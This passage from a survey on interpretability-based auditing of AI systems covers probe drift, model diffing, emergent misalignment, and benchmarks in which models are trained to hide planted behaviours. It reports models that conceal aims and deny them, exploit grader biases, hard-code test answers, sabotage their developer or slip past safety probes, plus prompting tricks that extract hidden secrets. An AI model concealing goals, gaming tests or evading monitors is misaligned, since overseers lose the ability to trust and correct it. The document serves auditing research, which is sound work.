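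A shift can also disable the alarm without any rotation. If training had instead lowered the first entry by 2 in every position, the activations would be (0, 1, 5) and (−1.5, 0, 5). The old vector would score them 0.8 and −0.9, still in the correct order but both below the threshold.

An auditor can distinguish these cases by running the old probe on labelled examples and then fitting a new one.

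| Old threshold | Old probe's ranking | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | The activations have shifted, and the threshold needs resetting |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The direction has changed, and the probe needs refitting |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information has gone, or is in a form this kind of probe cannot read |

#### How quickly probes go out of date

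In the experiments of Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information remained. Dingeto repaired them by running the same inputs through both checkpoints and fitting a map from the new activations to the old:

h_old ≈ A h_new + b

Here A is a table of multipliers and b is a list of constants. The map restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift, so training had changed the activations in ways beyond the simple rotation in the example above.

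Fitting the map requires no labels, so the method suits concept vectors that have none, such as those Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero. It needs the old checkpoint, or at least its recorded activations.

A probe's threshold can fail even when its direction still works. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes used as safety filters on language models. After a model update, refitted probes separated the two classes about as well as before, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate.

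Following what a system learns is harder when training uses a probe's own score as a signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the activations for harmful text moved across a fixed probe's threshold until the probe flagged none of them. A new probe could still have separated harmful from harmless text. When the researchers refitted probes during training, the probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees.

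Other probes last much longer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. The probes remained about as accurate on two later versions of each model, even though the direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. At that angle, the old direction still picks up about 82% of a signal along the new one (the cosine of 35 degrees). *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) found that one type of probe for predicting a model's performance also carried over to much later checkpoints, while another type deteriorated badly.

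These results don't show how long probes generally stay accurate, so an auditor has to measure this for each system. Suppose a probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% over 400 training steps, and the auditor can tolerate a loss of five points. Testing the probe every 200 steps would then leave some margin, as long as training stayed similar.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Re-testing shows whether old findings still hold, but it can't reveal anything the auditor had no probe for. Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed. In the simplest form, a researcher runs both versions on the same inputs, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and then interprets the difference, which is the difficult part.

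#### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice also caused broad misbehaviour, so the problem is not limited to models that copy bad examples.

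The OpenAI team looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misbehaviour, and calculated how much each feature's average strength changed.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose strength had risen.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
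4. They examined the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several other features concerned sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice, which also brought out their other habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account because it extracted the relevant part of activation space before any misaligned model existed.

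The toxic persona feature's activation rose more in every misaligned model in the study than in any aligned one. The team had ranked the features partly by how much their activation rose in some of those same models, which makes this result less impressive. A more informative result came from a model trained to cheat at programming, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test even though the feature had become more active.

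The team also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misbehaviour appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. An auditor could use this to detect contaminated data that behavioural tests miss. But the team compared separate models trained on different mixtures, not successive checkpoints of one model, so the result doesn't establish that the feature would give advance warning during a single run.

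Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and how to trigger it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they did not test whether the third step would work without a known misbehaviour to measure.

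Comparing the misaligned model with only the original also mixes the effects of harmful training with the effects of the training data's subject matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. For example, a feature for medicine that rose by 0.5 in both fine-tuned models would cancel out, while a toxic feature that rose by 0.3 in only the misaligned model would remain.

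#### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) assumes that the auditor knows nothing about the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues took 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or keeping a word secret. They ran each model, and the same model before fine-tuning, on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

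The researchers then turned these average differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its average difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "cat coffee".

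To measure how useful this was, the researchers gave the results to an automated auditor built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. This auditor identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an auditor that had 50 prompts but no access to the differences. It earned one of the top two grades, which required more specific detail, in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the other auditor.

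The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so a model can fit the data better by representing that subject constantly, even where it is irrelevant. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along the difference with the original model's values, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models tested.

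The method works less well when the training is varied. When the researchers mixed equal amounts of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the auditors could on average name only the broad subject at best. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91% therefore comes from artificially easy cases. A self-directed learning system might leave a readable trace if it practised one kind of task for weeks, but perhaps not if its experience was varied.

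#### Before and after training as an assistant

The J-lens can reveal some effects of this broader kind of training. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model, which had learned only to predict text, with the version Anthropic had trained further to act as an assistant. In one prompt, the user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. While the assistant model was still reading this sentence, its top J-lens words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a safe dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safe". The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The two models still gave similar replies.

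In another test, the researchers told both models not to think about a named thing while copying a sentence. Both copied the sentence perfectly. Words beginning with "fail" appeared among the assistant model's top five in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the base model. These words never appeared when the instruction was to think about the thing. The researchers cautiously interpret this as a sign that the model monitors itself, but they have not shown that the words result from a failure to suppress the thought rather than from the instruction.

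These comparisons are evidence that training changed when and how the model represents its reactions. But some of the prompt sets were small (the one for bereavement had nine prompts), and the researchers chose the prompts to provoke particular reactions. With only two versions to compare, they couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible.

#### Differences that are not new knowledge

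Rotation can make old knowledge look new. Suppose a sparse autoencoder had one feature for each of the two vectors in the exposed-king example. After the rotation, the first feature would stop activating for exposed kings and the second would activate twice as strongly. An auditor might report that the program had lost one concept and gained another, when only the way it stored the knowledge had changed. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a change in concepts from a change in storage, and recommend treating any feature that seems exclusive to one version as a hypothesis.

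Bricken and colleagues reduce a different source of confusion by changing the model and the data separately. They train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then adapt it in three stages: to the original model with the new data, to the fine-tuned model with the old data, and to the fine-tuned model with the new data. A feature that appears only in the last stage is more likely to come from the fine-tuning.

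If the developer shares only outputs, an auditor can still use a language model to summarise how the answers of two versions of the system differ. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which this method matched a sparse autoencoder on many measures, but it finds only differences that appear in the answers.

### Following features through reinforcement learning

With many checkpoints, an auditor can follow a feature through training, but only if the feature keeps the same identity throughout. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint number their features arbitrarily, so feature 12 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 12 at the next. Using the last checkpoint's dictionary for all of them can also fail. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the table that a language model uses to score its next word, and found that a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint could not describe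 the early ones.

Du and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, at 13 checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints together, then froze it and measured each feature's drift as its average strength at the end minus its average strength at the start.

Most of the change was in about ten features, and the change was largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mainly marked formatting, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Those that grew weaker related more to the content of the problems.

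To test causation, the researchers then added the strengthened directions to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Adding random directions did not have this effect. The share of answers that were correct in any format changed much less. The first stage of training had therefore mostly taught the model to present answers in a form the grading program could recognise.

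Longer training did improve the model's mathematics. During 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The team also found a small set of features that the model needed for arithmetic, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain. An auditor who examined only the features that changed most would have concentrated on formatting and might have overlooked this slower improvement.

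The method is impractical for continuous auditing in one respect: its dictionary covers only the checkpoints in its training set, and retraining it to include new ones can renumber the features. An alternative, SAE-Track, adapts each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one, but Du and colleagues consider it poorly suited to detecting new features.

They also studied a model that learned from problems people had supplied, whereas in self-play the problems change along with the model. A feature for endgames might become more active just because the program now reaches more endgames, so an auditor would need the fixed set of inputs to see whether the program itself had changed.

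### Knowledge outside the weights

Some systems learn without changing their weights. An early example was Voyager, which researchers at Nvidia and several universities built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. It used GPT-4 to propose tasks, write short programs to carry them out, and check whether the programs had worked. Voyager stored the successful programs in a library and retrieved relevant ones for later tasks, often combining them into more complex skills. GPT-4's weights stayed the same, so everything Voyager learned was in the library and its other records.

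Anyone could read those programs, like the archived code of the hyperagents described earlier. In principle they are far easier to audit than a list of activations, because an auditor can find out when an entry appeared and delete it to see what happens.

Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations to check. If an agent has 200 stored skills and puts five into each prompt, there are about 2.5 billion possible sets. Skills that are harmless alone could be harmful together, and nobody could test every set.

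The effect of the text also depends on the model that reads it. Suppose a customer-service agent stores the note "Customers who received refunds gave five stars". The note is true and contains no instruction, but the model might respond by offering refunds nobody requested. An auditor who read only the note could easily approve it.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) examined agents that improved themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found that safety could deteriorate in each case. Accumulating memories weakened some agents' safety training, and agents that created and reused tools introduced security flaws. The problems affected even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An audit of the underlying model alone could not have detected a fault that came from the agent's memory.

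Interpretability can help connect the text of a memory entry to its effects. If the weights are unchanged, a concept vector in the model keeps the same direction, so an auditor can run the same tasks with and without the entry and compare the activations as well as the actions. In the refund example, the auditor could look for signs that the model was pursuing ratings. The auditor would still need to check the probe's threshold, because the added text might shift the scores.

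### When to audit again

Some checks take little enough compute to run throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends testing every 25 to 50 steps whether a model's general behaviour has drifted from the original, and measuring changes in its representations at every checkpoint. It reserves more detailed analysis for selected checkpoints. An auditor could use a similar schedule and examine the system more fully when certain events occur.

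| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new training stage, reward or source of tasks | Compare the versions before and after, and repeat the main behavioural and causal tests |
| A probe misses its agreed accuracy or false-alarm rate | Reset the threshold or refit the probe, then repeat the causal test |
| A feature linked to misbehaviour rises more than it does in harmless training | Examine recent experience and test for related misbehaviour |
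| A sudden gain in ability, or a new kind of self-generated task | Compare the nearest checkpoints on either side, using old and new inputs |
| New memories, skills or code | Read the changes and repeat the safety tests with the new material in use |
| A change to the evaluator or the improvement procedure | Repeat the whole audit, since earlier results relied on the old one |
| None of these by the end of a fixed period | Audit anyway, because the triggers cover only changes that someone anticipated |

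Barez and colleagues recommend deciding before training starts what range of a measurement is acceptable and what will happen if the measurement falls outside it. Otherwise, a developer who is pleased with a new ability may be tempted to explain away the warning that came with it. The survey's full procedure also includes intervening in the training and testing the system again afterwards. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

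## Testing audits on models whose secrets are known

An audit that finds nothing wrong is hard to interpret, because the system may be harmless or the auditor may have missed the problem. Nobody can tell which with an ordinary system, since nobody has a complete list of what it learned. Researchers therefore train models to have a particular secret, aim or habit, and count how often auditors find it without being told what it is. They can also give the auditors different tools and see which ones raise the success rate.

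### Planting knowledge in a model

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally.

1. They chose a starting model, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and had it play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.
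2. They planted the behaviour in one of two ways. Some models trained on 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.
3. They trained the model to keep quiet about it, because the new models often confessed when asked. A program collected prompts that drew out confessions, and a language model rewrote the replies to remove them. Half of the models trained only on the rewritten replies. The other half also received the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, a method called KTO, which made them more secretive.
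4. They tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out the behaviour. All the models showed it more strongly than the original Llama did.

The last step prevents a scoring error. If the secrecy training had erased a behaviour instead of hiding it, an auditor who correctly reported nothing would have been counted as failing.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues proposed evaluating audits through a game in which one team trains a model with a hidden problem and other teams try to find the problem. They used the model described earlier that exploits supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate.

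Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its aim. It first trained on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all such scoring programs. Some were harmless, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. Researchers can use the other five to test whether the model has a general aim or only 47 separate habits.

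An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found one of the model's habits, but must find the aim behind those habits to win. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams succeeded. They contrast this with a similar game by Taylor and colleagues, in which seeing only the models' outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

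Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this model relied on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. An auditor of a self-directed learning system may have no such record to search.

Four teams are too few to compare tools precisely, and a team that has learned a model's secret cannot be tested on that model again. Later studies have therefore used language models as auditors, since each run can start without knowledge of earlier ones.

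### Reading a secret or making the model say it

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared methods that read activations with methods that use only inputs and outputs. They trained three kinds of model:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never says it. The word appeared nowhere in its training examples, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
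- The side-constraint model receives an extra instruction in Base64, a common way of encoding text, and follows it without revealing what it says. The instruction might be to reply in Polish.
- The user-gender model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the result from one tool, then had one guess at the word, five at the instruction or one at the gender, depending on the task. Blind guessing would identify the gender half the time, so a given success rate means less on that task than on the other two.

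#### Two kinds of question

When the auditor saw ordinary exchanges, information from the logit lens and from sparse autoencoders raised its success rate in most cases. The researchers repeated the procedure on the original models, which had not learned the secrets. Information from those models did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The side-constraint task was a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some Base64. The comparison with the original models is good evidence that the useful information came from the planted knowledge.

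Many sparse autoencoder features are active all the time and reveal little, so the researchers ranked the features by

score(f) = average strength of f × log(1/d_f)

where d_f is the share of all text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature with strength 2 that is active on 1% of text scores 9.2, while one with strength 4 that is active on half of all text scores only 2.8. Even after this filtering, short lists of words helped the auditor more than written descriptions of the features.

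The researchers then asked the models directly for their secrets. The most effective approach was to prefill the reply by writing its first words, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. A related approach, introduced by Marks and colleagues, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model learned in training to keep secrets as an assistant, but it may not keep them when it writes as a user. These approaches succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side-constraint and user-gender tasks. Reading activations also beat the plain exchange on both tasks, but by a smaller margin.

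Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker result to how models refuse. A model can decline to name its secret word without representing the word at all, so the activations may not contain it. Auditors should therefore read activations while the model is doing something that requires the secret. In an earlier experiment with the word game, reported in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the model wrote hints about the secret word "smile". As it did, the logit lens gave "smile" a high probability at about layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word.

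Nearly every method, including prefilling, failed when the researchers asked directly about the Taboo word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Prefilling worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language.

#### An artefact in an earlier draft

In an earlier draft of the study, reading activations looked much more effective on the Taboo model. The researchers had trained the Taboo and user-gender models only on material connected with the secrets, which biased the models' activations towards those secrets all the time. Minder and colleagues found the same overfitting in narrowly fine-tuned models. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage shrank. A developer who had relied on the earlier draft would have bought an auditing tool that exploited a weakness created by the way the test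 models were trained.

### AI agents as auditors

In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, the researchers chose the tool and the auditor only made a guess. An auditing agent is a language model that runs the investigation itself, in a loop:

1. Look at the evidence so far and write down some hypotheses.
2. Choose a tool and a test that could tell them apart.
3. Run the test.
4. Keep, revise or drop each hypothesis.
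5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then write a report.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a run in which interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then tested and confirmed this suspicion.

Anthropic built three auditing agents. One of them, the investigator, played Marks and colleagues' auditing game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and won 13% of the time. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

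Running more agents makes it more likely that at least one finds the answer. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding it, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. But the outer loop would still have to pick that agent's report out of nine or so wrong ones, some of them probably well argued.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour a researcher has specified. In 88% of runs, its test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

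Anthropic warns that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for the final test, so the scores may be too high. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not, so a tool that helps an agent may be less useful to a human auditor, and vice versa.

#### Testing for false accusations

All these scores rise when an auditor finds problems, so an agent that suspected everything could do well on some of them. A test should also include models with nothing to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an auditing agent work together to examine five models. The pair identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves,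 and two harmless models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used their 56 models to compare tools on a larger scale. Their agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under audit and had at most one other tool in each experiment. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten predictions. A run counted as a success if any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

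With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Many of these successes were easy because, for example, a model that flatters everyone also flatters the auditor. Prefilling, writing the user's side, and continuing raw text without a chat format left the rate almost unchanged, at about 35%.

The same three techniques worked much better when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all on the model under audit and returned the results together. With this support, raw text continuation reached 58.0%, writing the user's side 53.2% and prefilling 51.6%. No tool that used activations did as well overall.

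The results depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models.

| How the team planted the behaviour | How the team trained secrecy | Activation tools, on average, compared with chat alone | Output-only tools with a helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten replies only | 46.9%, against 40.2% | Up to 86.6% |
| Documents | Confessions as bad examples too | 3.5 points worse | Up to 82.6% |
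| Conversations | Rewritten replies only | About the same | Modest gains |
| Conversations | Confessions as bad examples too | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better |

Interpretability tools beat plain questioning only in the first row, where the best output-only tool did far better than they did. That tool may work especially well on the document-trained models, because continuing raw text resembles how they learned the behaviour. In the last row, no tool made much difference.

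Among the activation tools, activation oracles and one form of steering each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because its output then included false confessions of faults and the agent wasted time on them.

#### Cases where one tool mattered

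One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about laws to regulate AI, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those subjects. With activation oracles, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, but with each of two output-only tools it found it in 15.

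No activation tool helped find the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper, revealed the behavior in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated people from different companies.

#### Why good evidence did not always help

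Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal relevant evidence when they tested it alone but fail to improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe several causes.

Agents often left a tool unused. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available without a helper. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

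With other tools, the agent skipped questions it would otherwise have asked. One was a set of transcripts from Petri, an automated system that places models in prepared scenarios, many about sabotage. Agents that read summaries of these transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up on Petri's suggestions. Compared with agents that had only chat, those with the summaries found excessive deference to users more often but missed a model's concern for animal welfare much more often.

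Agents also struggled to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person who knew how programmers cheat on tests, might have understood the clue.

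The scores are hard to generalise because each one measures how well a particular agent used a tool, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared. Better agents could raise the low scores for sparse autoencoders, but those agents might also get more from plain questions.

### Agents with natural language autoencoders

AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in Marks and colleagues' game. They gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of conversation, a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and a search tool for the training data. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked knowledge of the published paper about the game, which contains the answer.

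Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the hidden aim without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not done reliably. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations across the reply. Some of these described the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases" or something similar. An agent that could only chat with the model could see the chocolate, but not that the model connected it with a wider pattern.

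The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea. Anthropic's earlier study had found interpretability tools important for winning this game. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents in that study succeeded when the sparse autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the data.

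For their own test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text without those documents. The natural language autoencoder still had one advantage, because it started as a copy of the audited model and so inherited what that model had learned. This is legitimate in an audit, since a developer can copy its own model, but an outside auditor would need the model's weights as well as recorded activations.

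#### When searching the data worked better

When agents could search only the first-stage training data, they often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the natural language autoencoder didn't help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and looked there. The autoencoder raised the success rate of these agents.

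This result has three limitations. The autoencoder revealed the general aim when applied to a layer just before the middle of the network, but not when applied to a layer two-thirds of the way through. The researchers knew from earlier work where to look, but an auditor of an unfamiliar system would have to try several layers, with a separate autoencoder for each. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

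The third concerns grading. The researchers thought the earlier study's grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to reward it. They compared the new rules with their own judgement on 22 reports and finalised them before grading all the runs. The change is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence their tool produces, and grading by someone outside the project would have been more convincing.

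### Comparing agents with published experts

The correct answers for testing an agent can come from planted knowledge or from work that human experts have already published, which the agent is asked to repeat. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found several reasons to distrust the resulting scores.

The test used six published analyses of how small parts of language models work together on a task. In one task, the model has to supply "Mary" as the recipient in a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink. Attention heads are components that carry information from one token to another, for instance by copying a name to the end of the sentence. Experts had explained what each of the relevant heads does.

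The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, investigated one component at a time. In each round it studied the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments, often using sentences it had written itself. It used about 14 tool calls per component. A second language model, GPT-5, then judged which of the experts' explanations best matched the agent's.

The agent came fairly close to the experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step. More autonomy therefore brought no consistent gain by this measure. The measure scores only the final explanation, so it may have missed a gain. An agent that tested its idea on unusual sentences gets the same score as a system that guessed correctly.

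#### Why agreement is weak evidence

The experts' explanations were not always right. One published analysis described an attention head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published explanation.

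A more serious problem is that models may remember the published answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John task without giving it any experimental results, it listed the individual attention heads and their published roles. It had not mentioned recognising the task during its investigation, and it usually described its findings in different words from the experts', so a reader of its reports would not easily have noticed that it knew the answer. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the published answer. On another task, Claude gave no sign of knowing the paper but could still guess a mechanism close to the published one.

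To see how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers gradually replaced its experimental results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply when α rose above 0.7, so the agent must have been using the results to some extent. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have read the results correctly despite the noise, or it may have supplied the missing information from memory, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

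#### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that does not need experts. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. The researchers exchange the weights that decide where a head looks (KQ) and, separately, the weights that decide what it copies (OV), and define the distance between two heads as

dist = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

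where JSD measures how much the model's predictions for the next word change after each exchange. They then check whether the heads that an agent has grouped together are close to one another and far from the rest. If a head's average distance is 0.1 to its own group and 0.4 to the nearest other group, its score is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75. Scores near 0 or below mean that the groups have little basis in how the model behaves.

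On five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average and the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than chance but usually worse than the experts'. The score depends only on the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads, describe what they do wrongly, and still get the same score.

Researchers who plant knowledge in a model already know the right answer, so they do not have to rely on experts who may be mistaken. But once a benchmark's answers are public, later models may train on them, and an auditing agent built on those models could recall a secret instead of finding it. Benchmarks therefore need new planted behaviours from time to time, or at least a check that the agent cannot name the planted behaviours before the audit starts.

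### Does planted knowledge resemble self-taught knowledge?

The main objection to all these tests is that a model with a planted secret may be a poor substitute for a system that learned something by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that brief, narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. Knowledge built up over a long period from varied experience could be spread more widely. Cywiński and colleagues raise the same concern about secrets that emerge from several stages of training. If this concern is right, interpretability tools would do worse on real systems than on the benchmarks.

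Another limit is that researchers can plant only behaviours they can describe, because they have to write 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour. The tests therefore measure how well auditors find things that people already have words for. They give little evidence of whether auditors could find concepts like AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, which grandmasters could partly learn but nobody could define.

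The artificial models may be harder to audit in one respect, because their makers trained them specifically to resist questions. A system that picked up a bad habit through self-play might not have learned to hide it, so a few direct questions or a look at its games could be enough to reveal it.

Defenders of tests with planted knowledge can reply that no other kind of test lets researchers count what an auditor missed. Anthropic's agents have found unplanned behaviours in real Claude models, and the audit of Opus 4.6 traced replies in the wrong language to faulty data. These successes show that the tools can work outside controlled experiments, but nobody knows how many other problems the same audits missed.

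Researchers can also make these artificial cases more realistic. Cywiński and colleagues diluted their training data, and Sheshadri and colleagues varied both how they planted the secrets and how they trained the models to hide them. A tool that does well under all these conditions deserves more trust than one that does well under only one, but AuditBench found no tool that did well under all of them. If narrow training does make secrets easier to read, we have little reason to expect a tool that fails on narrowly trained models to work on harder cases.

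In a closer test, researchers would plant only the cause of the knowledge and let the system learn by itself. The model that learned to cheat at programming is a step in this direction, because it developed other misbehaviour that nobody had trained into it. For a chess program, researchers could add a small secret reward for keeping both knights, let the program train by self-play, and give auditors its checkpoints but not the reward formula. The researchers would know the reward but not exactly what the program had learned from it. It might value knights directly, or it might prefer the closed positions in which knights are useful. The researchers would have to run their own experiments to find out what it had learned before they could score the audits.

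## What reading a system's representations cannot establish

Reading a system's activations gives weaker support than it seems to for an auditor's claim that the system lacks some knowledge, that one account of how it works is the right one, or that it has told people what it knows. This would be true even if an auditing tool found every planted secret.

### Showing that knowledge is absent

Suppose a program teaches itself computer security by attacking simulated networks, and its developer wants to claim it has not learned how to shut down a power grid. An auditor reads the program's activations and finds no sign of that knowledge. This result covers only what the auditor's tools could read. The J-lens covers only a small part of the variation in a model's activations, natural language autoencoders lose some of that variation, and a probe detects only one chosen concept.

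A tool can explain most of the variation in a system's activations and still miss most of the concepts they represent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, which stood in for concepts, so they could count how many an autoencoder found. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 directions. In the more realistic version of the experiment, the most common directions appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7–9% of the directions and the best found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones.

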